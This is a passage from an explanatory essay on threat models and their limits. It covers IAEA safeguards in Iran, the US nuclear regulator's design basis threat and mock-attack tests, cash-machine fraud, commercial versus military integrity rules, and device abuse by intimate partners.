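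The agency stopped its inspections on the first day and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In early July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. Further US and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again.

The most worrying part of the stock is uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this material on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the rest of the estimate depended on Iran's information and on operating records. The total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as one significant quantity, so Iran had just over 10. Dawn's *UN nuclear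 watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* likewise reports that the material would be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further. Dawn adds that the agency and Western governments believed most of it had survived.

IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month, Reuters reported in November 2025. A year after the bombing, they still had not seen it. In its June 2026 report, the agency acknowledged that it had lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at the affected sites and could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The 440.9 kg figure is therefore an estimate of what existed before the bombing.

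Inspectors also lost access to facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not damaged. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA confirmed that 13 of them were unaffected. In the period covered by the agency's June 2026 report, inspectors entered only the Bushehr power station, which counts as three of the 13. Over the following months they entered none, according to the four Western governments quoted in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in September that the agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities.

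The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council that month. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), this was the first such report in 20 years, and the board's stated reason was an older dispute over uranium traces at undeclared sites. By November, inspectors had returned to Bushehr but to none of the bombed sites. In its 13 November report, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

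Iran declared an enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency says it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored some of its highly enriched uranium. Satellite pictures had earlier shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying.

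Iran defends its refusal with a version of the secrecy argument about guard plans. In a statement to the board in November, reported in Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), Iran suggested that the governments demanding inspections want intelligence for another attack. The worry has some basis, because the board has asked the agency to report the locations, quantities and chemical forms of Iran's uranium, and two of the governments that want this information have bombed the sites. In the safeguards system's threat model, the inspected state is the adversary and other governments receive the inspectors' findings, but Iran regards some of those governments as attackers.

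But the bombing explains only part of the gap. In February 2021, more than four years before the strikes, Iran stopped giving inspectors access to the workshops that make and assemble its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also stopped applying an additional agreement that gave inspectors broader access to information and sites. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, judges that the strikes did major damage to the verification system as well as to Iran's nuclear programme.

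The bombing may have delayed an Iranian bomb by destroying machines, but it also left inspectors unable to track the material. Whether the delay outweighs that loss depends on how much of the uranium survived and who controls it, which nobody outside Iran can currently determine. The loss of tracking makes theft harder to detect, as well as diversion by the state. If an insider removed a container from the tunnels, the IAEA would have no up-to-date inventory to reveal the loss, and only the Iranian guards would be in a position to notice.

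## How did US regulators decide which attackers a nuclear plant must stop?

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants and hire the guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, writes the design basis threat that owners must be able to defeat. Police, soldiers and other parts of the government are responsible for dealing with anything worse.

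Only part of the design basis threat is public. The regulation describes attackers in general terms, such as whether they might arrive by boat, while secret supplements cover details such as weapons and ammunition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that the agency can revise the supplements without a new regulation if the changes stay within the public wording. Some members of the public called this secret rulemaking. The agency replied that the supplements are only guidance and that the regulation contains all the legal requirements for owners. But the regulation does not give the number of attackers, so outsiders cannot tell how large a team the guards are prepared to stop.

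### Enemies of the United States

US regulators distinguished the owner's responsibility for defending a plant from the government's before they introduced the design basis threat. *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission, exempts owners from protecting a plant against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". Officials at the time worried that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. They wanted to make clear that private companies did not have to repel attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

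The division was sensible because no electricity company can fight an air force. The wording is awkward, though, because it makes the division depend on who the attackers are. A guard under fire cannot tell whether the attackers work for a foreign government, and "other person" could cover almost anyone.

The design basis threats describe what attackers can do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had two in its regulations since 1979, one for sabotage and one for theft or diversion. Power plants have to guard only against sabotage, while fuel factories that handle large amounts of weapons-usable material also have to guard against theft and diversion. The NRC treats them differently because it considers used reactor fuel too big, hot and radioactive to attract thieves.

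The agency applied the same reasoning to the Catawba power plant, which in 2005 received permission to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium. The assemblies held enough plutonium to trigger the theft rules. But each was more than 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than 6% plutonium. A thief would have needed a large quantity of this fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a bomb, so the NRC exempted the plant from several theft requirements.

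### From truck bombs to coordinated teams

Vehicle bombs hit the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recalls that vehicle bombs and heavily armed ground assaults were the main worries at nuclear plants before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that has long pressed for stronger security. The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the sabotage model, at first only one carried in a four-wheel-drive land vehicle. Barriers and checkpoints are the natural countermeasure because they keep a bomb farther away, where its blast does less damage.

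The NRC strengthened the model by order in April 2003. It called the new version "the largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law, in an announcement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. Owners had to enlarge their guard forces, add patrols and posts, check vehicles farther from the plant and screen workers more thoroughly. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the regulation itself and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, and threats from air and water.

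The revised regulation took effect in April 2007. It added several abilities to the public description of attackers and kept others that were already there. Some of the countermeasures against these abilities came from the 2003 orders, and others came from later security rules.

| What the attackers can do | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Attack in several groups from several directions | More guards, patrols and posts |
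| Combine a vehicle bomb with an assault | Barriers, and vehicle checks farther out |
| Bring a bomb by boat | Controls on approach by water |
| Attack the plant's computers | Cybersecurity plans |
| Get help from one or more insiders | Background checks and stricter access |
| Use incapacitating agents | Gas masks for armed guards |

The 2007 regulation also describes attackers willing to "kill or be killed". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its models had assumed that level of commitment from the beginning, so the guards' planning accounted for suicidal attackers before the public wording included them.

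To choose the size of the attacking force, the NRC's staff worked with intelligence and law enforcement agencies on a statistical study of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. Some members of the public wanted the model to include at least 19 attackers, the number who took part on 11 September. The NRC answered that an official US report had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, but acknowledged that the FBI had counted one act by four teams. How the attacks are counted makes a large difference because each team had only four or five members, and a plant that can stop five attackers might not stop 19.

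Past attacks are an uncertain guide because terrorists usually choose targets with far weaker defences than a nuclear plant, and a group planning to storm a reactor would presumably bring more people. The NRC tried to correct for this by studying attacks on protected facilities separately, but it found few.

### The limits of a private guard force

The NRC drew on intelligence, but it limited the threat model to attackers that private guards could reasonably be expected to defeat. The available countermeasure therefore helped determine the threat model.

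The NRC argued mainly that guards could generally carry only weapons civilians may own, so it was unreasonable to expect them to defeat an attack that would take military weapons to stop. Critics suspected that the agency was basing its view of what was reasonable on cost. In a 1987 case brought by UCS, a federal court had ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate. The agency denied having done so, though it said cost could play a part in how owners meet the requirements.

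That denial is only partly convincing. The law limits which weapons guards may carry but not how many guards a plant may hire, so a plant could stop a larger team of attackers by doubling its guards, without any new weapons. The NRC must therefore have also judged how many guards are reasonable, and it is hard to see how it could have done that without considering money.

Other critics argued that federal guards should take over if private guards cannot handle a threat. The NRC has no power to order this and opposed the idea. It feared that a plant with two kinds of employee under separate commands would be harder to keep safe during an attack. The agency also refused to define exactly where the owner's duty ends and the government's begins, preferring joint planning with police and federal agencies. If attackers are more capable than the threat model assumes, the NRC expects the guards to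 keep fighting with "a graded reduction in effectiveness", and police or soldiers would then have to arrive in time.

In January 2009, the NRC's staff proposed adding more attacker abilities to the secret part of the model, but the proposal failed when the commissioners split 2–2, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Critics complained that the model left out weapons terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades.

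### Why the model leaves out aircraft

After 2001, the NRC declined to add a hijacked airliner to the design basis threat, though many people had expected it to. Stopping a plane in flight could take anti-aircraft missiles, which belong to the military. Someone would have to confirm that the aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire within minutes, and a missile or falling wreckage could kill people nearby. The NRC preferred to rely on the armed forces and on tighter airline security.

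Critics proposed physical barriers instead of missiles. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California group, petitioned for "beamhenges", screens of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from the reactor and break up an aircraft before it hit. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule supported these or similar barriers. The NRC's argument about military weapons does not apply to steel screens, because they do not require authority to fire on an aircraft.

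The agency rejected the screens for a different reason: it considered existing measures sufficient. Since 2002 it had required owners to prepare to keep the reactor and the used fuel cool after losing large parts of a plant to fire or explosion. These preparations are useful whether the fire starts with an aircraft, a bomb or an accident. The NRC also commissioned engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found a low likelihood that an aircraft crash would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The full studies are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the result depends on the plants and aircraft chosen.

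Lyman reports that al Qaeda considered crashing a plane into a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because its planners mistakenly thought the airspace was protected. The episode supports the critics' view that the threat was real, although Lyman himself now writes that there are "no practical protective measures" against a hijacked jet.

In 2009 the NRC issued a separate rule for new reactors. Designers must analyse the impact of a large commercial aircraft and show that, with less reliance on the plant's operators, either the reactor core would stay cool or the containment building around it would stay intact, and either the used fuel would stay cool or its storage pool would hold. Westinghouse had proposed steel plates on the inside and outside of its AP1000 reactor's shield building in May 2007, before the NRC published a draft of the rule.

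Existing reactors did not have to meet the new standard because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already considered them adequately safe and described the rule as an extra margin for new designs. Aircraft therefore remained outside the threat model, even though new plants had to withstand them. The agency justified the exclusion by citing the limit on private guards' weapons and by arguing, as in the 1967 rule, that such an attack would be "in the nature of" an attack by an enemy of the United States. Two years earlier, however, it had insisted that its threat model did not depend on who the attackers were.

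The NRC has never required defences against drones either, according to Lyman. Stopping a small drone may not take a missile, so the argument that defence would require military weapons is weaker for drones than for jets. However, plant owners may lack the legal authority to bring a drone down. A rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would have owners report suspicious activity by uncrewed as well as crewed aircraft, which may help the authorities find a drone's pilot but would not stop the drone.

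### What mock attacks can test

The NRC began testing guards with mock attacks in 1991. The attackers used a kind of laser tag as they tried to fight their way into a plant and simulate destroying a "target set", a group of safety components whose loss could melt the reactor's fuel. By 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and guards at 27 of those tested failed to stop the attackers.

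That is a failure rate of 47%, and it might have been higher if owners had not strengthened their security before the tests. Lyman says the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, which the NRC did in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal objection. After dissenting staff took their concerns to the press, the NRC restored the programme. The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC was about to adopt the plan when the 2001 attacks made that politically impossible. In 2005, Congress required the agency to conduct exercises at each plant at least every three years.

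Results have improved a great deal. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at 5–10% a year. The Congressional Research Service reports that mock attackers simulated destroying or damaging a complete target set in one of the 23 inspections in 2012. The improvement probably reflects better guards, since the threat model had become tougher in the meantime.

A plant's success against mock attackers is weak evidence that it could stop attackers who exceed the design basis threat. The mock attackers have to stay within that threat, because the NRC cannot fairly penalise an owner for losing to a force the owner had no duty to defeat. Suppose a plant would stop 95% of attacks within the design basis threat but only 20% of those that exceed it. If half of real attacks exceeded it, the plant would stop 57.5% of all attacks, but its exercises would suggest 95%. The exercises cannot show how many real attacks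 would exceed the design basis threat, and there have been too few attacks on nuclear plants to estimate this reliably.

In April 2026 the commissioners decided that by 2028 owners would run the exercises and the NRC would observe, much as the industry had proposed before 2001. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, who argued that owners know their plants best and could make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC would still choose the target inside the plant. It would stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom hoped would encourage both sides to learn instead of trying to win. Routine security inspections would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

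Groom is right that local knowledge can improve a test, since real attackers might get the same knowledge from an insider. But an owner who helps plan the attack also has an interest in seeing it fail. Lyman adds that the NRC's staff had not offered the commissioners this option, and questions whether it is legal under the 2005 law. Dropping the labels would also make it harder to calculate a figure like 27 failures out of 57.

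### The proposed rule of June 2026

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader revision of its security rules, following an executive order from President Trump to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) estimates net savings of $561 million over 30 years at a 7% discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3%. The first figure is lower because a higher discount rate gives less weight to later savings. More than 99% of the savings would go to the industry. The published summary of costs and benefits does not quantify any change in the risk of a successful attack.

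The public had until 27 July to comment on the proposed security rule, which was not final by late October. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule, on the use of reactor test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) describes the plan as a move from detailed instructions to performance standards. The design basis threat would stay, but owners would have more freedom in how they met it. For instance, current rules require at least ten armed responders at each plant. Under the proposal, owners would determine their own minimum and could, with the commission's approval, rely entirely on police or other outside forces. Guards would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and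 each would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year.

A small reactor that could not release much radiation, whatever attackers did to it, does not need as many guards as a large one, so it makes little sense to require the same number for every design. At existing plants, the case for fewer guards and drills depends more on their good record under the stricter rules. The NRC asked the public whether new owners without such a record should be allowed the same reductions.

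UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal's aim is simply to save owners money. It also argues that local police have other duties, could arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. The proposal does require barriers to delay attackers until outside help arrives, and a plan for when the police are unavailable. Whether those conditions are enough would depend on how strictly the NRC judged each plant.

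UCS objects most seriously to the change in what guards must prevent. At present they must protect against "significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage". The proposal would instead require owners to prevent a release of radioactive material, from any source, that exceeds the dose limits in the licensing rules. This would also cover reactors without a conventional core, but it is more permissive, because an owner would meet the objective even if attackers melted the core, as long as the containment building kept the dose below the limit. UCS says the proposal would tolerate a release even greater than the one in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

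The NRC replies in its proposal that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage, but the new wording does not require them to continue. An owner could choose the looser standard if an analysis of the site showed that the dose would stay within the limit. Mock attackers might then no longer win by destroying enough equipment to melt the core. The NRC says it wants wording that suits new kinds of reactor. But another of its rules already offers future owners a flexible objective, and the NRC asks the public whether they would gain anything from the change. That question weakens the case for changing the standard at older plants.

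Both sides, including UCS, favor stronger protection against the theft of certain fuels, such as the more highly enriched uranium that many new reactor designs would use. After 2001 the NRC tightened security for the most and least sensitive categories of nuclear material at fuel facilities. It wrote no specific measures for the middle category because only research and test reactors then held material in that category. This became a problem once companies planned to use such fuel in power reactors.

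The proposal would also relax the rules for handling security information, such as guard plans. Owners currently have to keep this information on computers with no network connection and discuss it only over equipment the NRC has approved. Under the proposal, they could view it through secured networks and use commercial encryption that meets a federal standard. The agency argues that computer security has improved and that the current rules slow down companies trying to design security into new reactors. It also calls the rules inconsistent with "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors".

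This last reason is the weakest. Excusing guards from fighting a foreign army does not reduce foreign spies' interest in the guards' plans. A government could steal the plans over a network and pass them to a small armed group, whose attack would fall within the threat model. The argument also conflicts with the NRC's 2007 statement that its threat model "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality of the adversaries".

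## What happens when a threat model is carried over to a setting it does not fit?

The NRC wrote its threat model for the plants it regulates. Other organisations borrow a threat model, often without noticing, because the experts they hire bring it with them. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of cash-machine systems turned to the government sector for people who understood codes and ciphers.

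*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compared the thefts that cash machine designers had prepared for with the thefts that happened. A later magazine version adds that the designers adopted a threat model along with military know-how. The attackers in this model were technically sophisticated and might break the code or manipulate transactions between the machine and the bank, but very few thieves did either.

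### How banks made and protected PINs

In the system that most banks used, a computer encrypted the customer's account number with a secret "PIN key" and took the PIN from the result. Anderson gives an example:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Account number | 8807012345691715 |
| Encrypt it with the PIN key | A2CE126C69AEC82D |
| Replace letters with digits (A with 0, B with 1, and so on) | 0224126269042823 |
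| Keep the first four digits | 0224 |
| Choose an offset | 6565 |
| Add the offset digit by digit to get the customer's PIN | 6789 |

The offset lets customers choose their own number but adds no secrecy. Anyone who had the PIN key could forge a card for any account at the bank, so the designers put most of their effort into guarding it. Two officials each carried one part of a separate key to the cash machine and typed it in. The bank's central computer encrypted the PIN key with this separate key before sending it to the machine. At the computer centre, banks were supposed to keep their keys in a security module, essentially a PC in a safe, so that programmers would see keys and PINs only in encrypted form. The designers wanted to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two bank employees worked together.

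### How thieves took the money

Anderson did the research in 1992 as an expert for hundreds of customers suing British banks over "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine debits they said they had not made. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements, searched the literature and drew on his own experience of designing cryptographic equipment for financial firms.

Most of the thieves did not need to break a code. One bank clerk issued an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. Two men convicted in Winchester had watched customers type their PINs and copied the full account numbers from discarded receipts onto blank cards. One large bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account, so a thief could put a victim's account number on his own card and withdraw the victim's money with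 his own PIN. Theft of cards from the post accounted for an estimated 30% of British payment card losses.

Anderson also listed the weaknesses that most worried the makers of encryption equipment, such as security modules that a thief could open with a drill. Only two of these had led to losses, and he thought both cases could just as easily count as mistakes in how the banks had set up their systems. In the magazine version, he instead looked for skilled attacks among hundreds of documented failures, and again found two. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians programmed a communications device to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting.

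Theft by staff was probably far more common. Anderson estimated that if a bank with 50,000 employees issued cards and PINs through its branches instead of by post, it might expect staff to steal them about twice per business day. Banks in English-speaking countries dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, which for this bank would be 500 people, or about two per working day. The estimate therefore seems to allow one such theft for every dismissal. It could be too high, because banks dismissed people for other reasons too, or too low, because they did not catch every thief.

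Anderson's cases are not a random sample. He was working for the banks' customers, had to hold back some material for legal reasons, and could study only thefts that had come to light. A skilled attacker might leave fewer traces than a clerk. We can't tell from his cases what share of fraud was technical, but they show that a bank could guard its keys well and still lose money through its branches and the post.

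In one case that came close to an experiment, a bank had kept thefts low by requiring two people to control unissued cards and PINs. To cut costs, a protégé of the deputy managing director abolished this requirement, and losses increased tenfold. Managers in the affected departments kept quiet to protect their careers.

Strict secrecy could even hide a fraud. At another institution, a programmer arranged for the computer to issue only three different PINs, planning to forge cards by the thousand. Staff handled the letters containing PINs so carefully that nobody saw any PIN but their own, so it took some time for anyone to notice the repetition.

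### Why the banks didn't believe their customers

When customers complained about disputed withdrawals, British banks told them they were lying, mistaken or the victims of dishonest friends and relatives. As evidence, the banks pointed out that most of these withdrawals were near the customer's home or workplace. They argued that a computer security problem would cause disputed withdrawals at random around the country, and concluded that customers had been careless with their cards.

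But thefts by bank staff also tended to occur at machines in the victim's neighbourhood, so the pattern was no reason to suspect the customer more than the clerk. Banks that had not considered theft by their own clerks took the pattern as further proof that their systems were sound.

The banks' confidence also kept them from collecting better evidence. Branch staff turned complaints away, and without central records nobody could look for patterns. When the woman in Hastings complained, her bank harassed her, and it learned the truth only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed. Other dishonest employees could see that banks dismissed complaints, which made stealing safer.

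In June 1992, the minister responsible for bank regulation claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the official figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson guessed one in 10,000, or 300 a day. Some errors did serious harm. In 1985, a court in England convicted a teenage girl of stealing £40 from her father, after her lawyers advised her to plead guilty because she had no defence. It later turned out that the bank had made a clerical error and nothing had been stolen.

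American banks had less freedom to trust their own systems. In 1980 a New York court believed a customer's denial of a withdrawal over the testimony of the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. False claims cost the average bank an estimated $15,000 a year, and many banks installed video cameras at their machines. The rule gave banks a reason to investigate disputes, whatever their threat model.

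In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson calls the threat model behind cash machines "completely wrong" and puts much of the blame on military habits, which stressed secrecy. Designers built the system around a secret PIN, and the banks' legal strategy assumed the PIN had stayed secret. Nobody planned how to settle disputes fairly. The designers also assumed that banks would have, or would hire, the expertise to use the equipment properly.

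The model may not have suited the armed forces very well either. Anderson cites a survey of US defence organisations which found that poor implementation was their main security problem too. Designers there would pick a certified component and copy its description instead of working out what their own system needed.

### One invoice under two sets of rules

Military needs also influenced the rules for who may use which computer files. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) described a computer system mathematically and defined "security" and "compromise" precisely. In its developed form, their model gives each file a level of secrecy and each user a clearance. Users may not read files above their clearance. If they can read one file while changing another, the second must be at least as secret as the first, so that nobody can copy secrets into a less protected file. A further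 rule limits access to users with specific permission. In the model, a system that starts in a secure state and obeys the rules at every step can be proved to stay secure.

These rules are designed to stop the wrong person from reading something. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial computer security, and argued that companies usually worried more about the wrong person changing something. They identified two main commercial protections. One is the well-formed transaction, in which users can change a record only through approved procedures that keep it consistent. Bookkeepers did this long before computers, by entering each payment in two places so that the accounts had to balance. The other is separation of duties, which prevents any one person from carrying out every step of a transaction.

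Suppose a purchasing clerk invents a supplier and writes an invoice for £9,000 of printer parts. Her company classes its orders, delivery records, invoices and payments as confidential, and she has clearance for confidential files. She enters an order, records that the parts have arrived, enters the invoice and approves the payment.

The company has lost £9,000, but none of this breaks the military rules. The clerk has read only files she had clearance to read and written only to files at the same level, so no secret has moved to a less protected place. Her manager gave her permission to use all four files. The system is therefore still secure in Bell and LaPadula's sense.

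Well-formed transactions alone would not have stopped the clerk. An approved program might issue payment only if the order, delivery record and invoice matched, but they would match because she wrote all three, and the accounts would balance. Separation of duties would make the fraud much harder, because someone in the warehouse would have to confirm the arrival of parts that did not exist, and another employee would have to approve the payment. She would need at least one accomplice, or a colleague who signs without checking.

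Conversely, the commercial rules would not stop the clerk from reading what every real supplier charges and selling the list to a competitor. They also don't suit every business. Critics pointed to a security product that financial firms trusted even though it broke some of Clark and Wilson's rules.

NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting held in October 1987 in response to the comparison. The National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, co-sponsored the meeting, so at least some defence officials took the criticism seriously.

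### When the attacker owns the phone

A bank wants to stop a thief once it knows about the theft, but in a home, the threat may be the person who bought the device and controls its settings.

*Safe at Home* (Slupska, 2019) reviewed forty studies of smart-home security and found that they almost entirely left out abuse by an intimate partner. Yet the studies covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 types of threat, according to *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020).

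Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, asked 89 people in New York City how abusers use technology. They held focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Twenty of the 89 participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared phone plan. Twenty-eight described victims who had shared their passwords while the relationship was still good. Participants often suspected spyware, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases.

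The researchers call the typical abuser a "UI-bound adversary", someone who logs in and does harm through the ordinary user interface. Most of this is misuse rather than attack, since the abuser is able, and often entitled, to use the device. The figures are not estimates of how common each kind of abuse is, because all the survivors were women who had come to city centres for help, most had left the relationship, and one professional might be describing many clients. But the accounts are good evidence that abusers can do severe harm without technical skill.

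Ordinary login protections work badly against an intimate partner because they are designed to stop a remote stranger. A husband probably knows the name of his wife's first pet, a typical answer to a security question. Two-factor login requires a code sent to the user's phone as well as a password, but a partner may be able to read the code on the locked screen. Biometric checks can also fail. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who unlocked her husband's phone by placing his hand on the fingerprint reader while he slept. A case manager interviewed by Freed and colleagues described an abuser who took over a victim's Facebook account. The site sent its login codes to a phone number he controlled, so the security measure kept her out.

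Attackers' motives also differ. Bellini, who has studied programmes for abusive partners, notes that designers of defences against phishing and fraud mostly have in mind attackers who want money. Such defences can work by making an attack cost more than it earns, but that may not deter someone who wants control. Schneier remembers working through the combinations of a four-digit padlock at home as a child. Ten thousand combinations might discourage a burglar, but he had unlimited access to the lock and a free day to try them.

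Locking an intruder out at once, the usual response to a break-in, can also be dangerous. An abuser who loses access to a victim's phone may become violent, so advocates sometimes advise the victim to leave the access in place for a while. Many survivors can't afford the alternative, a new phone on a separate plan.

Designers can look for these threats if prompted. Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, used a smart lock to examine risks to people instead of the system. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, analysed a smart speaker with two checklists. STRIDE, from Microsoft, lists technical threats such as impersonation, tampering and denial of service. HARMS, which they developed themselves, covers harassment, access, restrictions, manipulation and surveillance.

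Both checklists, HARMS and STRIDE, revealed the risk that someone would listen through the microphone. Only HARMS revealed that an abuser could have the speaker read out cruel messages, or register another adult as a child and then apply parental controls, while only STRIDE revealed that someone could open the speaker and disconnect the mute button. The comparison covers one device, and the people who applied both checklists had invented one of them, so it is an illustration rather than a fair test. It does support their advice to use the two together.

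Some threats are hard to remove even after designers have noticed them. Hutchings, in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, points out that a parent checking that a child has reached school and an abuser following a partner use the same feature in the same way. Software can't distinguish the two uses, so a company can't block the abuser without breaking the feature for the parent.

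The clearest change to a product default concerns the small Bluetooth trackers that people attach to keys and bags. People who feared that someone had hidden one in their belongings used to have to guess the make, download the matching app and, in many cases, scan by hand in several places. In May 2024, Apple and Google introduced automatic warnings on iPhones and Android phones when an unknown tracker is moving with the user, even if it is paired with the other company's system, so victims can now learn of a tracker without first suspecting one.

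Other defaults still favour the abuser. Hutchings notes that the administrator of a household account keeps control of it by default, even after losing physical access to the devices. Freed and colleagues suggest that companies review each new feature from an abuser's point of view before releasing it. Their example is an app that displays the user's recent locations on its welcome page. Removing the display would barely affect most users and would make the app less useful to a stalker.

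### The case for borrowing

Borrowing a threat model takes less work than building one, and other people have already tested the countermeasures that come with it. In the early 1970s, cash machines were new and banks had little record of fraud to study, so without a borrowed model they would largely have had to guess. The borrowed countermeasures also gave some protection. A thief with a stolen card and three attempts at a four-digit PIN should succeed with only about one card in 3,333, provided the bank issues PINs properly. Two-factor login fails against many abusive partners, but it still protects survivors from strangers who have stolen their passwords.

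Skilled attacks were probably rare partly because the encryption worked, as defenders of the banks' model could argue, but that does not fully explain it. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, and only 300 of these processing centres had bought security modules by late 1990. Programmers at the others could usually find the PIN key without much effort, yet Anderson found few thefts that depended on it.

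A better defence is that rare attacks can become common. Anderson warned that organised criminals in many countries had ignored cash machines for years, then caused dramatic losses once they took an interest. The fastest-growing method in 1993, building false terminals, was already fairly technical. One such terminal was a vending machine in an American shopping mall that sold cigarettes and recorded each customer's card data and PIN. According to the magazine version, the only apparent countermeasure was to replace magnetic cards with something harder to forge. Methods kept changing, and card fraud later moved to online purchases.

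Anderson therefore wanted banks to plan for skilled attacks as well. Researchers at a Canadian bank had estimated that finding one of the keys that protect PINs on international networks would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time, which organised criminals could afford. But banks first had to stop thefts that cost less to commit. About 4,000 people opened bank accounts in Cambridge every October, and their cards and PINs arrived in college pigeonholes that anyone could reach. Anderson's own bank had no way to send a card by registered post.

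## Can a defence against one threat make another worse?

A defence against one threat can make another worse in two ways. It can directly worsen the second threat, as when locked gates delayed the emergency crew at the hypothetical laboratory. It can also lead adversaries to switch to another target or method, which is called threat substitution.

Before anyone attacks, designers can check whether a defence would directly help another threat by asking how the device would behave in other emergencies. Substitution, in which adversaries switch to a different attack, is harder to predict because it depends on how they respond, and it can usually be seen only in records of what they did next. The residual-risk formula accounts for direct help but not for substitution.

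### Hijackers who wanted to bargain

Before 2001, most hijackers wanted something in exchange for their hostages, such as money, the release of prisoners or a flight to another country. Airlines therefore taught crews to cooperate, land the aircraft and leave the rest to negotiators. This usually caused only a delay, whereas resisting might get a passenger killed.

A spokesperson for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, later confirmed that it had planned to negotiate with hijackers and had not considered suicide hijackers, according to AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem*. The article adds that nobody had hijacked an American aircraft for 15 years.

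Airport screening fitted the same threat model. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, found that metal detectors were set to pick up objects with at least as much metal as a .22-calibre handgun. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used knives. They wanted to use the aircraft as weapons, so cooperation could not save anyone. Almost 3,000 people died. Passengers on the last of the four aircraft fought back, and it crashed in a field in Pennsylvania before reaching Washington.

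### How the cockpit door worked

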